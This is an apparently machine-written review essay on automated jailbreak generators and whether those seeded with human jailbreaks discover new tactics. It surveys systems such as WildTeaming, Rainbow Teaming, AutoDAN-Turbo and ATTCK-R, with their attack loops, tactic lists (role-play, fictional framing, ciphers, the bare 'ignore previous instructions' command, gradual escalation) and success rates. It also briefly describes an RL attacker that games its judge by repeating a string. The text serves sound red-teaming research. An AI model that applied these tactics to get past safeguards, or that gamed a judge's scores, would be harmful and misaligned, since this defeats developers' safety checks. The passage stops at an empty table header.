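# Do attack generators seeded with human jailbreaks find tactics that humans have not used?

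## How attack generators draw on human jailbreaks

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with malware or weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. A related attack, prompt injection, uses text that makes a model follow instructions it should not trust. Attackers often plant this text in a web page, email or file that the model reads while doing another task. Developers look for both weaknesses in their own models, a practice called red teaming. At first, people wrote the prompts and read the replies themselves. That is slow and costly, so developers now leave much of the work to attack generators, systems that write attacks automatically.

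Many attack generators start from jailbreaks that people wrote, or from a list of the tactics in those jailbreaks. A tactic is any describable device in an attack, such as role-play or a false claim of authority, and one attack may use several. The starting material is usually called a seed. It is an open question whether seeded generators find tactics that humans have not used or mostly produce variations on their seeds.

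Suppose a developer tests a new model only with attack generators seeded with human jailbreaks, and the model resists their attacks. If the seeds keep the generators close to known attacks, the developer has learned little about how the model handles attacks unlike those, and still needs to know which ones the tests would miss.

There is good evidence that known attacks are a poor test of defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools, an attack succeeds if the model carries out the attacker's task. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of these defences, while a search algorithm that adapted its attacks to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. On a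 selected subset of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 entrants in a human red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time. The comparison is uneven, since it sets one program against a crowd competing for prize money, but the crowd did succeed where the program had failed. A generator seeded with human jailbreaks falls somewhere between a fixed list and a fully adaptive attacker, and much of the dispute among researchers is about how close it is to the list.

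### The attack loop

Nearly every attack generator runs some version of the same loop. An attacker model proposes a prompt, a target model answers it, a judge (usually another language model) scores the answer, and the attacker revises the prompt. PAIR, one of the baselines in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), uses close to the simplest version. Its attacker tries to draw out one specific harmful answer and rewrites the prompt until the judge decides the target has given that answer or the attacker runs out of attempts.

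Nasr and colleagues split the attack loop into four steps (propose, score, select, update) and fit human red-teamers into the same scheme. Their own search attack keeps a pool of past attempts. In each round, a language model sees a sample of these attempts with their scores and writes eight new candidates, which a separate critic model scores from 1 to 10. The graded scores matter because if the critic reported only success or failure, the attacker could not tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, and the search would become random guessing.

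Their reinforcement-learning attack runs 32 sessions of five tries each on every test case, then adjusts the attacker model's weights to make higher-scoring kinds of attack more likely. If the judge wrongly gives an attack a high score, training makes similar attacks more likely too. In one case, the attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which earned a high score but revealed almost nothing about the defence.

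Newer attack generators differ in what they update and when. Attackers trained in advance normally keep their weights fixed during an attack on a particular request, but the system in *Red-TTT* (2026) keeps updating them between rounds of the same attack. Other systems save material for later attacks. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) sorts red-teaming systems by what they keep for reuse: prompts or a trained attacker, archives of varied attacks, written strategies, or, at the most abstract, whole attack algorithms or programs. In *Genesis* (2025), for example, a strategist module reads the log of each attempt, summarizes the principle behind it and adds the summary to a library that the attacker uses in later attempts. *AutoRISE* (2026) argues that earlier methods refine individual prompts within a fixed strategy or fine-tune the attacker, but leave the method of attack unchanged. Its system rewrites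 the strategy's code, which in principle gives it more room to move away from its starting point than a system that can only reword prompts.

### Four places where human material enters

People supply much of what goes into the loop's first proposal through seed prompts, lists of tactics, fine-tuning data and the attacker model's pretraining text.

Seed prompts are the most direct way for a generator to draw on human jailbreaks. AutoDAN, another of the WildTeaming baselines, starts with a human-written jailbreak and mutates it with a genetic algorithm to make a chosen output more probable. (GCG, a third baseline, uses the target's gradients instead, and its output is often gibberish.) Researchers also use "seed" for the bare request that an attack is supposed to disguise. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues,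 2025), the attacker receives "seed prompts" of this second kind, half of them harmful and half harmless, which specify what to ask for but contain no jailbreak.

An attacker given a tactic list receives descriptions of tactics and has to apply them to the request. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a language model that picks from a library of attacks based on the test case and a record of how often each attack has worked and what it cost. A list can also be very short and easy to overlook. PAIR's instructions to its attacker explicitly name one tactic, supplying the opening words of the target's reply. According to *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, PAIR's attacks use this tactic most.

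Fine-tuning data puts human tactics into the attacker's weights. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) first trains its attacker to imitate the examples in a jailbreak dataset, then applies reinforcement learning. It starts with imitation because a model that knows nothing about jailbreaks has trouble finding an attack that works, and reinforcement learning needs some early successes to learn from.

Pretraining text is the hardest of the four to keep out. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) gives its attacker only a content policy or one example of the behaviour to elicit, with no human-designed strategies. *AutoRed* (2025) also uses no seeds, and steers its attacker with personas drawn from large pretraining corpora. But both attackers are language models whose training text presumably included many jailbreaks. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) uses such knowledge openly. It has a language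 model list ways to disguise a malicious request, such as prompt injection or a switch to a less common language, and puts the results into the prompts from which its attacker learns. No person picked the entries, but people had already written papers about both examples.

GPT-Red, OpenAI's attack generator, is a more telling case because it went through so much training. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe training it against a population of defending models that learned at the same time. They report that early in training it tried a bare command to ignore previous instructions. That is an old trick in the field, and it appears on the list of human tactics that the WildTeaming researchers published in 2024. Wallace and colleagues do not trace where the model got it. Pretraining is the likely source, but safety training is also possible, because GPT-Red began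 as a copy of GPT-5.5 and OpenAI had used earlier attack generators in training each of its production models since GPT-5.2. An unseeded generator is therefore one that nobody deliberately gives human attack material, though its earlier training may have included plenty of it unintentionally.

### WildTeaming, from chat logs to attacks

WildTeaming (2024) attacked models that are now long out of date. It remains useful because it shows every step from human text to machine-generated attack, and because later researchers have reused its list of tactics.

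The researchers, most of them at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, began with two public logs of conversations between ordinary users and chatbots, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Nobody had asked these users to attack the chatbots. The researchers took the single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, gave their prompts to a lightly safety-trained model, and kept the 16,854 that drew a harmful reply.

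They then read about 200 of these by hand and wrote down 35 tactics, each with a definition. Some are predictable, such as giving the model a persona or telling it to break its rules. Others are simpler, such as asking politely, hiding the request among irrelevant demands about style, or putting it in another format. Four of the 35 are formats (a conversation, a play script and two data formats), so if we group tactics that work in the same general way into families, there are rather fewer than 35 families.

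GPT-4 analyzed the remaining prompts. It extracted the plain request from each prompt, compared the two, and listed every tactic used to turn the request into the prompt, quoting the relevant passage and giving a reason for each. The researchers gave it the seed tactics and let it add a new one, with a definition, only if the list held nothing similar. This yielded 105,438 mentions of tactics. Many described the same tactic in different words, so the researchers used a sentence-embedding model to group the definitions by similarity of meaning, which produced 5,688 clusters. They ran the same analysis on other collections of prompts, including human-written jailbreak templates known as DAN ("do anything now") and a sample of PAIR's attacks.

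| Source of the prompts | Clusters | Tactic mentions | Prompts | Mentions per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chat logs | 5,688 | 105,438 | 16,854 | 6.26 |
| WildChat alone | 3,903 | 62,218 | 8,981 | 6.93 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M alone | 2,526 | 43,220 | 7,873 | 5.49 |
| DAN templates | 510 | 4,378 | 666 | 6.57 |
| PAIR attacks | 162 | 1,854 | 400 | 4.64 |

A larger sample will produce more clusters whatever its quality, so the chat logs' 5,688 clusters can't be compared directly with PAIR's 162. The two logs have 2,526 and 3,903 clusters separately but 5,688 together, so only about 740 seem to occur in both. This is probably both because people use far more tactics than a log of several thousand prompts can record and because the grouping splits single tactics into several clusters. For instance, one of the published sample clusters collects ways of setting a request in fiction, while another,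 on role-play as a rule-breaker, includes inventing an imaginary AI model without ethical guidelines, which could also count as a fictional setting.

The corpus contains only single messages, so it cannot include attacks that build up over several turns. It also draws only on conversations that the moderation tool flagged.

The researchers describe the jailbreak tactics they mined as "novel". They claim only that nobody had systematically documented these tactics before. Examples include opening with a content warning, assigning blame in advance for a refusal, and presenting the harm as humour. GPT-4 identified and named the tactics, but chatbot users had written all of the prompts that contained them, so the mining stage could not find tactics that humans had not used.

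An attacker model, Mixtral-8×7B, writes the attacks in the second stage, which the researchers call composing. They sample several mined tactics and give the model their definitions, sometimes with examples, and a plain harmful request to rewrite. In the main experiments, each attack combines four tactics. One is always the opening-words tactic that PAIR mostly uses, which keeps the comparison with PAIR even, and the other three are chosen at random. Two filters remove rewrites that are off topic or have lost their harmful intent, and the attacker tries again. The loop is looser than PAIR's because the target's answers help select the best finished attacks but do not shape the next one, which starts from a new sample of tactics.

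The method mostly produces recombinations, which are new attacks that join known tactics. Three tactics from 5,688 clusters can be combined in about 31 billion ways, and the researchers report that the method found up to 4.6 times more unique successful attacks than competing methods. The instructions also let the attacker add helpful tactics that are not on its list, so an attack may contain a tactic that none of the sampled definitions covers.

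### Three senses of "new"

WildTeaming uses "novel" in one of at least three senses that are easy to confuse. The word can mean that an attack is absent from the generator's seeds, from published descriptions, or from all recorded human attempts.

Designers can easily check whether a tactic is absent from the seeds, because they have the seeds. But its absence is little evidence that the generator invented it. If a generator seeded with role-play prompts produces a cipher attack, the tactic is new relative to the seeds, but people have used ciphers on language models for years. Such attacks are still useful to a developer worried about coverage, because a test can lack attacks that experienced jailbreakers already know.

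Comparing an attack with published descriptions is a stricter test of novelty. GPT-Red's most prominent discovery is an attack that passes off planted text as the target's own reasoning. Wallace and colleagues call it "independently novel" at the time of discovery, but add that a concurrent paper by another group also described it. The literature is, however, a poor guide to which jailbreaks people know. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which rely on ciphers. Most came from experienced red-teamers, through Anthropic's bug bounty programme or the British and American AI safety institutes, and a minority came from academic papers. Some of the red-teamers' submissions may well rest on published tricks, but someone who judged novelty by reading papers would not have had access to the submissions themselves.

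In the strictest sense, a tactic is new if it is absent from all recorded human attempts, and this is the sense that matters for whether machines have found tactics that humans have not used. Showing this requires a collection of human attacks large enough that a tactic's absence is evidence that people have not used it. WildTeaming's material is an obvious candidate, and Liu and colleagues used its taxonomy of 35 tactics to classify the attacks that their own system generated. But the taxonomy comes from about 200 chat prompts, all from 2024 or earlier, so people outside that sample may have used tactics that are missing from it.

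Researchers hold three views on how seeds affect a generator's chances of finding new tactics. *AutoRed* argues that methods that rewrite seed prompts still depend on those prompts, which limits how much of the space of possible attacks they cover. The opposite view is that seeds help, because a generator can build on known tactics and early successes to create tactics it was not given. The third view is that seeds matter less than what the judge rewards and whether the target keeps changing, which determine whether an attacker keeps exploring or settles on one trick that works.

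## The view that human seeds limit what is found

*AutoRed* argues that rewriting seed prompts keeps a generator close to those prompts, and WildTeaming's design strengthens that argument. WildTeaming lets its attacker go beyond the supplied tactics, but the instructions in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* also tell it to use as many of them as possible. Neither the filters nor the final selection favors attacks that use an unlisted tactic. If the attacker did find a good one, WildTeaming would not save it for later attacks.

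People who think human seeds limit what is found can accept that a seeded generator sometimes leaves its list of tactics. Language models vary their output, and a few of the attacks in a long run will probably contain something odd. They argue that these departures are accidents, that the search does not build on them, and that a developer reading the results will mostly see tactics from the list.

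*AutoRISE*, whose system rewrites attack code, argues more generally that a search over a fixed set of settings cannot add a new stage to an attack or treat different targets differently, because no setting represents either change. This is true, but it applies less well to free text, since a prompt can express any tactic that fits in a message. A search over prompts is usually limited by the instructions that steer it.

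### Rainbow Teaming's grid

The clearest case of a limit that people built in is the grid in *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024). To collect varied attacks, *Rainbow Teaming* uses MAP-Elites, a method from evolutionary search that keeps the best solution found so far in each cell of a grid. One axis has ten risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, and the other has ten attack styles, such as role-play and misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt.

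In each round, the program takes a stored prompt and picks a different cell for the rewritten version, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new risk category and then to fit the new style. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge compares that answer with the one the cell's current prompt drew. The cell keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful answer. After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the stored prompts drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

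This system starts without any human jailbreaks, since a language model writes the first prompts from the risk categories alone. But Samvelyan and colleagues chose the ten attack styles and wrote example rewrites for each by hand.

If the model is asked for a role-play prompt and writes one that works for some other reason, the program still files it under role-play, because it assigns the cell before the prompt is written and no classifier checks afterwards. This design avoids classifier mistakes and stops the rewriting model from skipping whole categories. But an eleventh style has no cell of its own. It could survive only by beating the prompt in a cell with another name, where a developer looking at the table would not notice it.

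The program encourages novelty in one way, by dropping rewrites that share too much wording with their parents, but an old tactic in new words easily passes this check. Later prompts also build on earlier ones, and versions that ignored the stored prompts or rewrote prompts only within their own cells did worse. However, prompts move only between cells that people defined. *RainbowPlus* (2025) lifts the limit of one prompt per cell but keeps the same two axes, so it can collect many more prompts in each style without adding a style.

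### What WildTeaming's tactic counts measure

WildTeaming has a far longer list than ten styles, and its experiments show what the extra length gains. The researchers attacked 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark for comparing jailbreak methods, and counted the clusters of tactics in the attacks. These are the results against Vicuna-7B, a small open model:

| Measure | WildTeaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
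|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with a successful attack | 93.1% | 94.3% | 89.3% |
| Average success at finding one to five distinct attacks in 30 tries | 88.1% | 59.5% | 19.4% |
| Average similarity between successful attacks | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.969 |
| Tactic clusters | 55 | 27 | 36 |

All three methods are about equally good at finding one attack. The second row averages the success rates for finding one attack, two different attacks, and so on up to five. AutoDAN's 19.4% is what we would expect from a method that nearly always finds one attack and never a second.

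AutoDAN's result is also a reason for caution about the last row. Its attacks are near copies of one another, yet they contain more tactic clusters than PAIR's. This is probably because AutoDAN starts from a human-written jailbreak that contains many tactics, and every mutated copy keeps them. If so, the count partly measures how much human material went in. WildTeaming's attacker receives four tactics for each attack, while PAIR's instructions name only one. The result of 55 against 27 is therefore decent evidence that an attacker covers more tactics with a human pool than without one. It doesn't show that the attacker invents tactics, because a generator that only copied varied tactics from its list would also score very well.

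If anything, 55 clusters looks low. WildTeaming succeeded on 148 of the 159 requests, and each attack used three randomly drawn tactics, so the successful attacks began with well over 400 tactic descriptions. The attacker may have turned many of these into the same few tactics. This count may also use broader groups than the mining stage did, which would help explain why PAIR has 27 clusters here and 162 in the researchers' analysis of prompt collections. WildTeaming's lead over PAIR is also smaller on GPT-4, the hardest target, where it has 39 clusters to PAIR's 29.

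The much larger cluster counts for whole collections of prompts come from samples of very unequal size, so it is fairer to compare collections with similar numbers of tactic mentions. The DAN templates yield 510 clusters from 4,378 mentions, while jailbreak templates from another collection, TrustLLM, yield 280 from 4,531, so two sets of known templates can differ by almost a factor of two at about the same size. PAIR's 162 clusters come from only 1,854 mentions, and smaller samples contain fewer repeats, which raises its number of clusters per mention. PAIR's attacks still seem less varied than the DAN templates, but these figures don't show how much more varied human attacks are than machine-generated ones in general.

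### A better search over the same list

WildTeaming picks its tactics at random, so the ceiling could come from a crude search rather than from the seeds. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) at the bank Capital One replaced the random choice with a learned one and kept the human material. They took 50,500 plain harmful requests and 13,311 tactics from the WildTeaming data. The tactics came from chatbot users, but the WildTeaming researchers had GPT-4 write the plain requests, although the paper describes both as crowdsourced.

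Their system uses a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one option and gets feedback only on that option. In each trial, the system samples 500 candidate pairs of a request and a tactic. An embedding model turns each text into numbers, and a second step compresses these to ten per text. A tiny neural network with 2,201 weights then uses each pair's twenty numbers to predict whether the attack will work.

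For each pair, the bandit draws a score from a normal distribution whose mean is the network's prediction and whose variance is σ² = λgᵀU⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the network's weights and U accumulates the gradients of pairs already tried. Pairs unlike anything tried before therefore get a wider spread of scores and a better chance of selection. The pair with the highest score goes to the attacker model, which writes the attack. The target answers, the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 marks the result as a success or failure, and the network updates. The system then blocks any pair that has succeeded, so the network has to find similar ones.

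A larger λ makes the scores more scattered and the search more exploratory. Zymet and colleagues call their exploratory setting "subtle" and their greedier setting "aggressive". They ran each for 10,000 trials against three targets. The ASR below is the share of those trials that succeeded.

| Target | Measure | Random choice | Subtle bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ASR | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
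| | Different tactics in successes | 2,293 | 2,904 | 4,068 |
| | Similarity of successes | 0.271 | 0.270 | 0.336 |
| Llama-3-70B | ASR | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| | Different tactics in successes | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| | Similarity of successes | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | ASR | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |
| | Different tactics in successes | 1,696 | 2,136 | 3,435 |
| | Similarity of successes | 0.266 | 0.269 | 0.353 |

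There was clearly a lot left to find within the human list of tactics. An aggressive bandit succeeded on 93.4% of HarmBench requests against Llama-3-70B, with up to 150 attempts per request and a single success counting as enough. Zymet and colleagues cite earlier results of 67.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds its own library of tactics from successful attempts, and 24.4% for Rainbow Teaming.

The counts of different tactics are weak evidence of variety, because many of the 13,311 tactics on the list are nearly the same and the counts mostly follow the number of successes. Random choice against Llama-3-70B, for example, had 876 successes and 876 different tactics. The similarity scores are more informative, and they show that the subtle bandit's attacks are as varied as those from random choice, while the aggressive bandit's resemble one another more, and increasingly so. Against Mistral-7B,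 the average similarity of its attacks rose from 0.258 in the first 500 successes to 0.417 by the end of the run.

Zymet and colleagues also grouped the tactics behind the subtle bandit's successes against Llama-3-70B into nine families. Four familiar families account for about 90% of the total: fictitious framing (31%), role-play (27%), obfuscation (22%), and attempts to make the request look legitimate (9%).

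The analysis that produced the nine families could not have found a tactic outside the list, so its result is not evidence of a ceiling. The researchers grouped the tactic descriptions that the bandit had selected, all of which came from the list. They did not group the attacks that the attacker then wrote, where an unlisted tactic would have appeared. They also set the minimum size of a family at 15, so a rare tactic could not have formed a family even if it was on the list. The nine families do show that more than a thousand differently worded entries rely on only a few kinds of device.

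Zymet and colleagues accept that attackers that devise their own strategies may find some that nobody has documented, and they value AutoDAN-Turbo for that reason. But they object that such systems have found only a few dozen new tactics over many trials and don't guarantee coverage of known ones. For a safety team accountable for known attacks, a thorough search limited by its human seeds may be the better choice.

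### Strategy collapse

A long list helps little if the search keeps returning to the same few entries. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) call this "strategy collapse" in *STAR* and argue that automated attackers overuse whatever already works, so they converge on a few well-known patterns, such as role-play.

As evidence, they compared 500 strategies from AutoDAN-Turbo with 500 from STAR, their own system. The average embedding distance between two strategies was 0.315 for AutoDAN-Turbo and 0.513 for STAR. One clustering method, which counts each outlier as its own cluster, found about 84 clusters for AutoDAN-Turbo and 198 for STAR. On other measures the gap nearly disappears. The Shannon index, which ecologists use to measure species diversity, was 4.53 for AutoDAN-Turbo and 4.64 for STAR, equivalent to roughly 93 and 103 equally common clusters. AutoDAN-Turbo's strategies are closer together,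 but how much less diverse they are depends a good deal on the measure.

AutoDAN-Turbo also learns its tactics from scratch, so seeding cannot be the cause of its collapse. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning have a similar problem, known as mode collapse. For a seeded generator, collapse adds to the limit set by its seeds, because a search that favours early successes will not even cover the tactics it started with. When Liu and colleagues passed STAR's strategies to GPTFuzzer, which repeatedly mutates prompts and keeps those that work, success rose but diversity fell.

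STAR is an unusual case for the ceiling argument because its seeds limit it in an exact mathematical sense. A language model first writes 100 seed strategies. STAR then finds a steering vector for each strategy, which is a direction in the model's internal activations that makes the model produce that strategy. It extracts the main axes along which these vectors vary and builds new vectors as v = μ + Σwᵢcᵢ, where μ is the average seed vector, the cᵢ are the axes and the wᵢ are random weights, so every new vector is a combination of seed vectors.

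But when the model turned the new vectors into words, some of the resulting strategies were not among the 100 seeds. Liu and colleagues name syntactic decomposition and paradoxical choice. The average distance between the new strategies was also greater, at 0.497 compared with 0.346 for the seeds. Presumably the model adds its own knowledge when it puts a vector into words. These results are evidence against the view that seeds strictly limit what is found, but a strategy missing from a list of 100 may not be new, and this list was written by a model.

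STAR's results also show how a developer who tracks only the attack success rate (ASR) could overlook a limit set by the seeds. Raising the number of seeds from 20 to 100 made the strategies more varied, increasing the average distance between them from 0.178 to 0.497. But the ASR against Llama-2-7B, the share of test questions on which an attack worked, barely changed. It was 76% with 20 seeds, 79% with 50 and 77% with 100.

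### Combinations that beat their parts

Supporters of seeded generators can accept most of this argument but reply that the limit matters less than it seems. A defence may recognise a persona and a strange output format separately but miss the two together. In that case, recombining known tactics exposes real weaknesses, even if it produces no new tactics.

WildTeaming's training experiments give this reply some support, because a defence against known templates gave almost no protection against composed attacks. The experiments compared versions of Llama 2 7B trained on different safety data, including one trained on public data that contained DAN templates. DAN templates had an ASR of 66.0% against a version trained without refusals and 27.3% against the version trained on the public data. The ASR of WildTeaming's composed attacks fell only from 71.0% to 67.7%. Those attacks also contain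 tactics that the DAN templates lack, however, so combining tactics may not be why they succeeded.

In the same experiments, however, only 1.7% of the composed attacks held out for testing succeeded after the researchers trained the model on a large sample of WildTeaming's own data, which included composed attacks. A model trained on enough combinations from one pool seems able to resist new combinations from that pool. If so, recombination loses its value once developers train on such combinations. But the test attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker that adapted to the retrained model would probably have succeeded more often.

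Using more tactics also does not reliably make an attack stronger. When Zymet and colleagues supplied three tactics instead of one, random choice did about as well against Mistral-7B, with 2,503 successes compared with 2,521. Against Llama-3.3-70B, the aggressive bandit's successes fell from 5,579 to 3,711, although they covered more of the requests. The bandit may have done worse because it had more to learn in the same number of trials. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports its best results with four tactics, on a validation set of 41 requests.

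Newer systems combine attacks more freely. In *JailbreakSkill*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) turn existing strategies into modules that an agent can refine, combine and add to. They report that this raised average ASR by 17.5 percentage points on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and by 48.6 points against GPT-5.4. These gains reflect refinement, combination and discovery together, so we cannot tell how much combination contributed. The new strategy they highlight presents a request as an unfinished document for the model to complete, which is close to what people were already doing. WildTeaming's 35 hand-collected tactics include hiding a request inside another task, and one of the human examples asks the model to continue a sentence.

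*RedDarwin* (2026) draws the distinction more carefully. Its system starts from 47 known jailbreak methods and has separate procedures for revising one method, combining several, and looking for strategies outside the original set. This separation helps, but it only records how the system made an attack, so an attack from the discovery procedure may still turn out to be a combination of known methods.

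To test whether a particular attack uses a new tactic, a researcher could list its tactics using an existing taxonomy, then try each tactic alone, and the full attack, against the same target with the same number of attempts. If the individual tactics fail and the full attack succeeds, the combination is useful, but it may contain no new tactic. To count as a new tactic, an element of the attack must fall outside the taxonomy, removing it must make the attack fail or work much less often, and adding it to other attacks should help them too. Given the 1.7% result, the researcher could also run the attack against a model trained on many combinations of known tactics. Most new combinations should fail against that model, so an attack that keeps succeeding is a better candidate for a new tactic.

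## The view that human seeds lead to new tactics

On this view, human jailbreaks are a starting point. Some already work, at least partly, so they give an attack generator the early successes it needs to learn from, as in Jailbreak-R1.

Seeds can also serve as a list of attacks people already know. A generator can compare each new attack with the list and pick out those that differ. Without the list, it may spend a lot of effort rediscovering old tricks, as GPT-Red did early in its training.

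Supporters of this view also dispute the charge that departures from the seeds are accidents that lead nowhere, because a generator can save them. If it works out why an unexpected prompt succeeded, names the reason and stores it with an example, later attacks can reuse the tactic and combine it with others. After many rounds, the stored tactics might be far from the seeds, even if every step was small.

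For this to work, the system has to correctly identify why an attack improved and keep finding tactics after the first few. Four systems published between 2024 and 2026 save their discoveries in roughly this way. They produce tactics that were not on their starting lists, but the ones their researchers highlight are mostly similar to tactics that people had already described.

### Naming what worked

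*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the best known of the four systems. The models it attacked, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo, are long out of date, but later systems have copied its design. Liu and colleagues define a strategy, their word for a tactic, as any text that raises the judge's score when the attacker adds it to a prompt.

The system begins with 50 harmful requests and an empty library. For each request, the attacker writes up to 150 prompts using any method, and a scorer model rates the target's answers from 1 to 10. The system then picks two of these attempts at random. If the second scored higher than the first, a summarizer model compares the two prompts and their answers to identify what made the second prompt stronger, then writes a name and a one-sentence definition for it. The library stores these with the stronger prompt as an example. The summarizer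 also receives the existing entries so that it can avoid duplicates.

The library stores each strategy under the target's answer to the weaker prompt. This is sensible because the attacker can then look up what has worked after replies like the one it just received. The system finds the stored answers most similar to the latest reply and takes the strategies that raised the score most. If the best gain was above five points, the attacker must use that strategy. If the gains were between two and five points, it may combine several strategies and develop them further. If all the gains were below two points, the system instructs it to avoid these strategies and find something else.

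The last rule fits the argument for seeds well because the generator then uses the list of known tactics to avoid repeating them.

The weak point is the summarizer's explanation. Two prompts picked at random can differ in a dozen ways, and the system never removes the named device to see whether the score falls again. Liu and colleagues had five evaluators read 20 prompts and choose the best description of each from a short list of strategies. The evaluators' agreement with the summarizer was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the names usually fit the prompts, but not that the named device caused the improvement.

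Some of the published entries don't match their own examples. One strategy is defined as helping the listener picture a future in which the desired behaviour has already happened, but its example refers to an earlier conversation in which the target supposedly gave the answer. That example fits much better under a separate entry, which covers prompts that imply a backstory in which compliance is normal. The library therefore seems to list one tactic under two names, so its size is a poor guide to how many tactics the system found.

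### Experts and satisfied users

On their first page, Liu and colleagues show a strategy that combines an expert's endorsement with testimony from ordinary users. They present it as one the system discovered without human intervention.

Earlier in 2024, Zeng and colleagues published an attack based on 40 human persuasion techniques, which Liu and colleagues use as a baseline. Liu and colleagues also give AutoDAN-Turbo's summarizer a list of 40 persuasion techniques, almost certainly the same ones, and tell it that it can save work by using a listed term whenever one fits. "Expert Endorsement" and "Non-expert Testimonial" are both on this list. The showcase strategy therefore combines two techniques that people had already named and that the researchers had supplied to the system, although the list does not include the pairing itself.

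Liu and colleagues say that AutoDAN-Turbo finds strategies "from scratch", which is partly fair. The attacker starts without any named tactics, although its instructions ask for "unique persuasion methods". But the summarizer's names and definitions go into the library and then into the attacker's later instructions, so the human list can affect the search once the first strategy is stored. AutoDAN-Turbo is therefore not a clean example of an unseeded generator. The list may also have contributed to the narrow range of strategies that STAR measured in AutoDAN-Turbo.

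Other entries are better evidence for the springboard view. One offers the target two options that both amount to compliance, and another embeds the request in a long passage of irrelevant description. Neither is among the 40 techniques, so the summarizer was not confined to its list. But both have human sources. The first is a "double bind", a familiar idea in psychology, and the library's definition of the second traces it to conversational hypnosis. WildTeaming had also recorded chatbot users hiding requests among irrelevant demands.

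These entries are new relative to the material that Liu and colleagues supplied. The researchers did not compare them with published jailbreaks or a human corpus, so they have not shown that the entries are new in either of the two stricter senses.

### Small steps across a conversation

*ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to multi-turn attacks. The attacker has up to eight turns to get a harmful answer from a target with an additional safety prompt, and it can retry a failed attack from a promising earlier turn. A judge marks each answer as no violation, a violation or a severe violation, and only a severe violation counts as success.

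After a successful attack, a language model reads the conversation and proposes tactics that may explain why the attack worked. Each proposal has a name, a definition and an example. To avoid duplicates, the system accepts a proposal only if its cosine similarity to the existing entries is below 0.85 (at 1, the embeddings would not distinguish the two). The library starts with 12 tactics, which Rahman and colleagues say came from pilot experiments. How much of this material people wrote is less clear than it is for WildTeaming.

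The researchers ran three attackers against eight targets, 24 pairs in all, and counted how often each tactic appeared in the final sets. Six of the eight most frequent tactics were seeds. The other two, "Progressive Context Anchoring" (67% of the pairs) and "Incremental Context Framing" (50%), were new. At first sight this is good evidence for the springboard view, because a tactic that arose by accident would not recur across so many attackers and targets.

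However, Rahman and colleagues publish only the names of these two tactics, not their definitions, and the names are close to synonyms. Both suggest building up context in small steps until the harmful request looks like a natural continuation. "Anchoring" might mean tying each request to something the target has already accepted, and "framing" might mean changing how the request looks, but that would be a small difference. The duplicate check did not merge the two tactics. One appeared in 16 of the 24 pairs and the other in 12, so at least four pairs contained both.

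On either reading, the tactics closely resemble gradual escalation, which people had documented well before. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan published Crescendo, a multi-turn attack of this kind, in 2024, and Rahman and colleagues cite it. The persuasion list in AutoDAN-Turbo includes "foot-in-the-door", the old sales technique of following a small request with a larger one. AutoRISE's seed techniques include gradual escalation by name.

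The attacker in ATTCK-R also has instructions to escalate gradually towards the harmful goal while keeping a plausible framing. A model that reads successful conversations and reports that context built up step by step may only be describing how the attacker followed those instructions. If so, it is unsurprising that the two tactics are so frequent, since every attacker had the same instructions. The two tactics are new compared with the 12 seed tactics, but probably not compared with everything the researchers gave the system.

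Rahman and colleagues also list four tactics that the system found only against particular targets. Their descriptions are less convincing because they mostly state the harm that the attacker was asking for, not a way of getting a model to help with it. One is about using phishing to exploit weaknesses in voting systems, and another is about fabricating production data to mislead regulators. The smallest attacker, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, produced all four, so a stronger model might better separate the tactic from the harm.

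Storing tactics seems to make attacks more successful. ATTCK-R's planning component alone succeeded on an average of 63.8% of harmful goals. Adding the tactic library and the ability to go back to an earlier turn raised this to 70.6%, and Rahman and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the library. But the library also records which tactics suit which goals, so some of the gain may come from choosing better among the original 12 tactics.

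### Room to change the attack itself

The system in *AutoRISE* rewrites the attack program itself, rather than only adding descriptions to a library. In each cycle, its coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the previous results, proposes a reason why they improved or got worse, and edits the program. The new version then runs for five minutes. If the overall score rises, the system keeps the edit. Otherwise, it reverts it.

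AutoRISE's developers at Microsoft tested how much this freedom matters by running three versions for 30 cycles each against GPT-4.1, all starting with the same nine human techniques. The first version could change only numerical settings, such as how often to use each technique. The second could also add techniques written as text templates, much as AutoDAN-Turbo adds strategies. The third could change anything in the program. ASR here means the share of attempts in a cycle that at least two of three judge models marked as successful.

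| What the agent could change | Highest ASR in any cycle | Mean ASR, cycles 18–30 | Mean overall score, cycles 18–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
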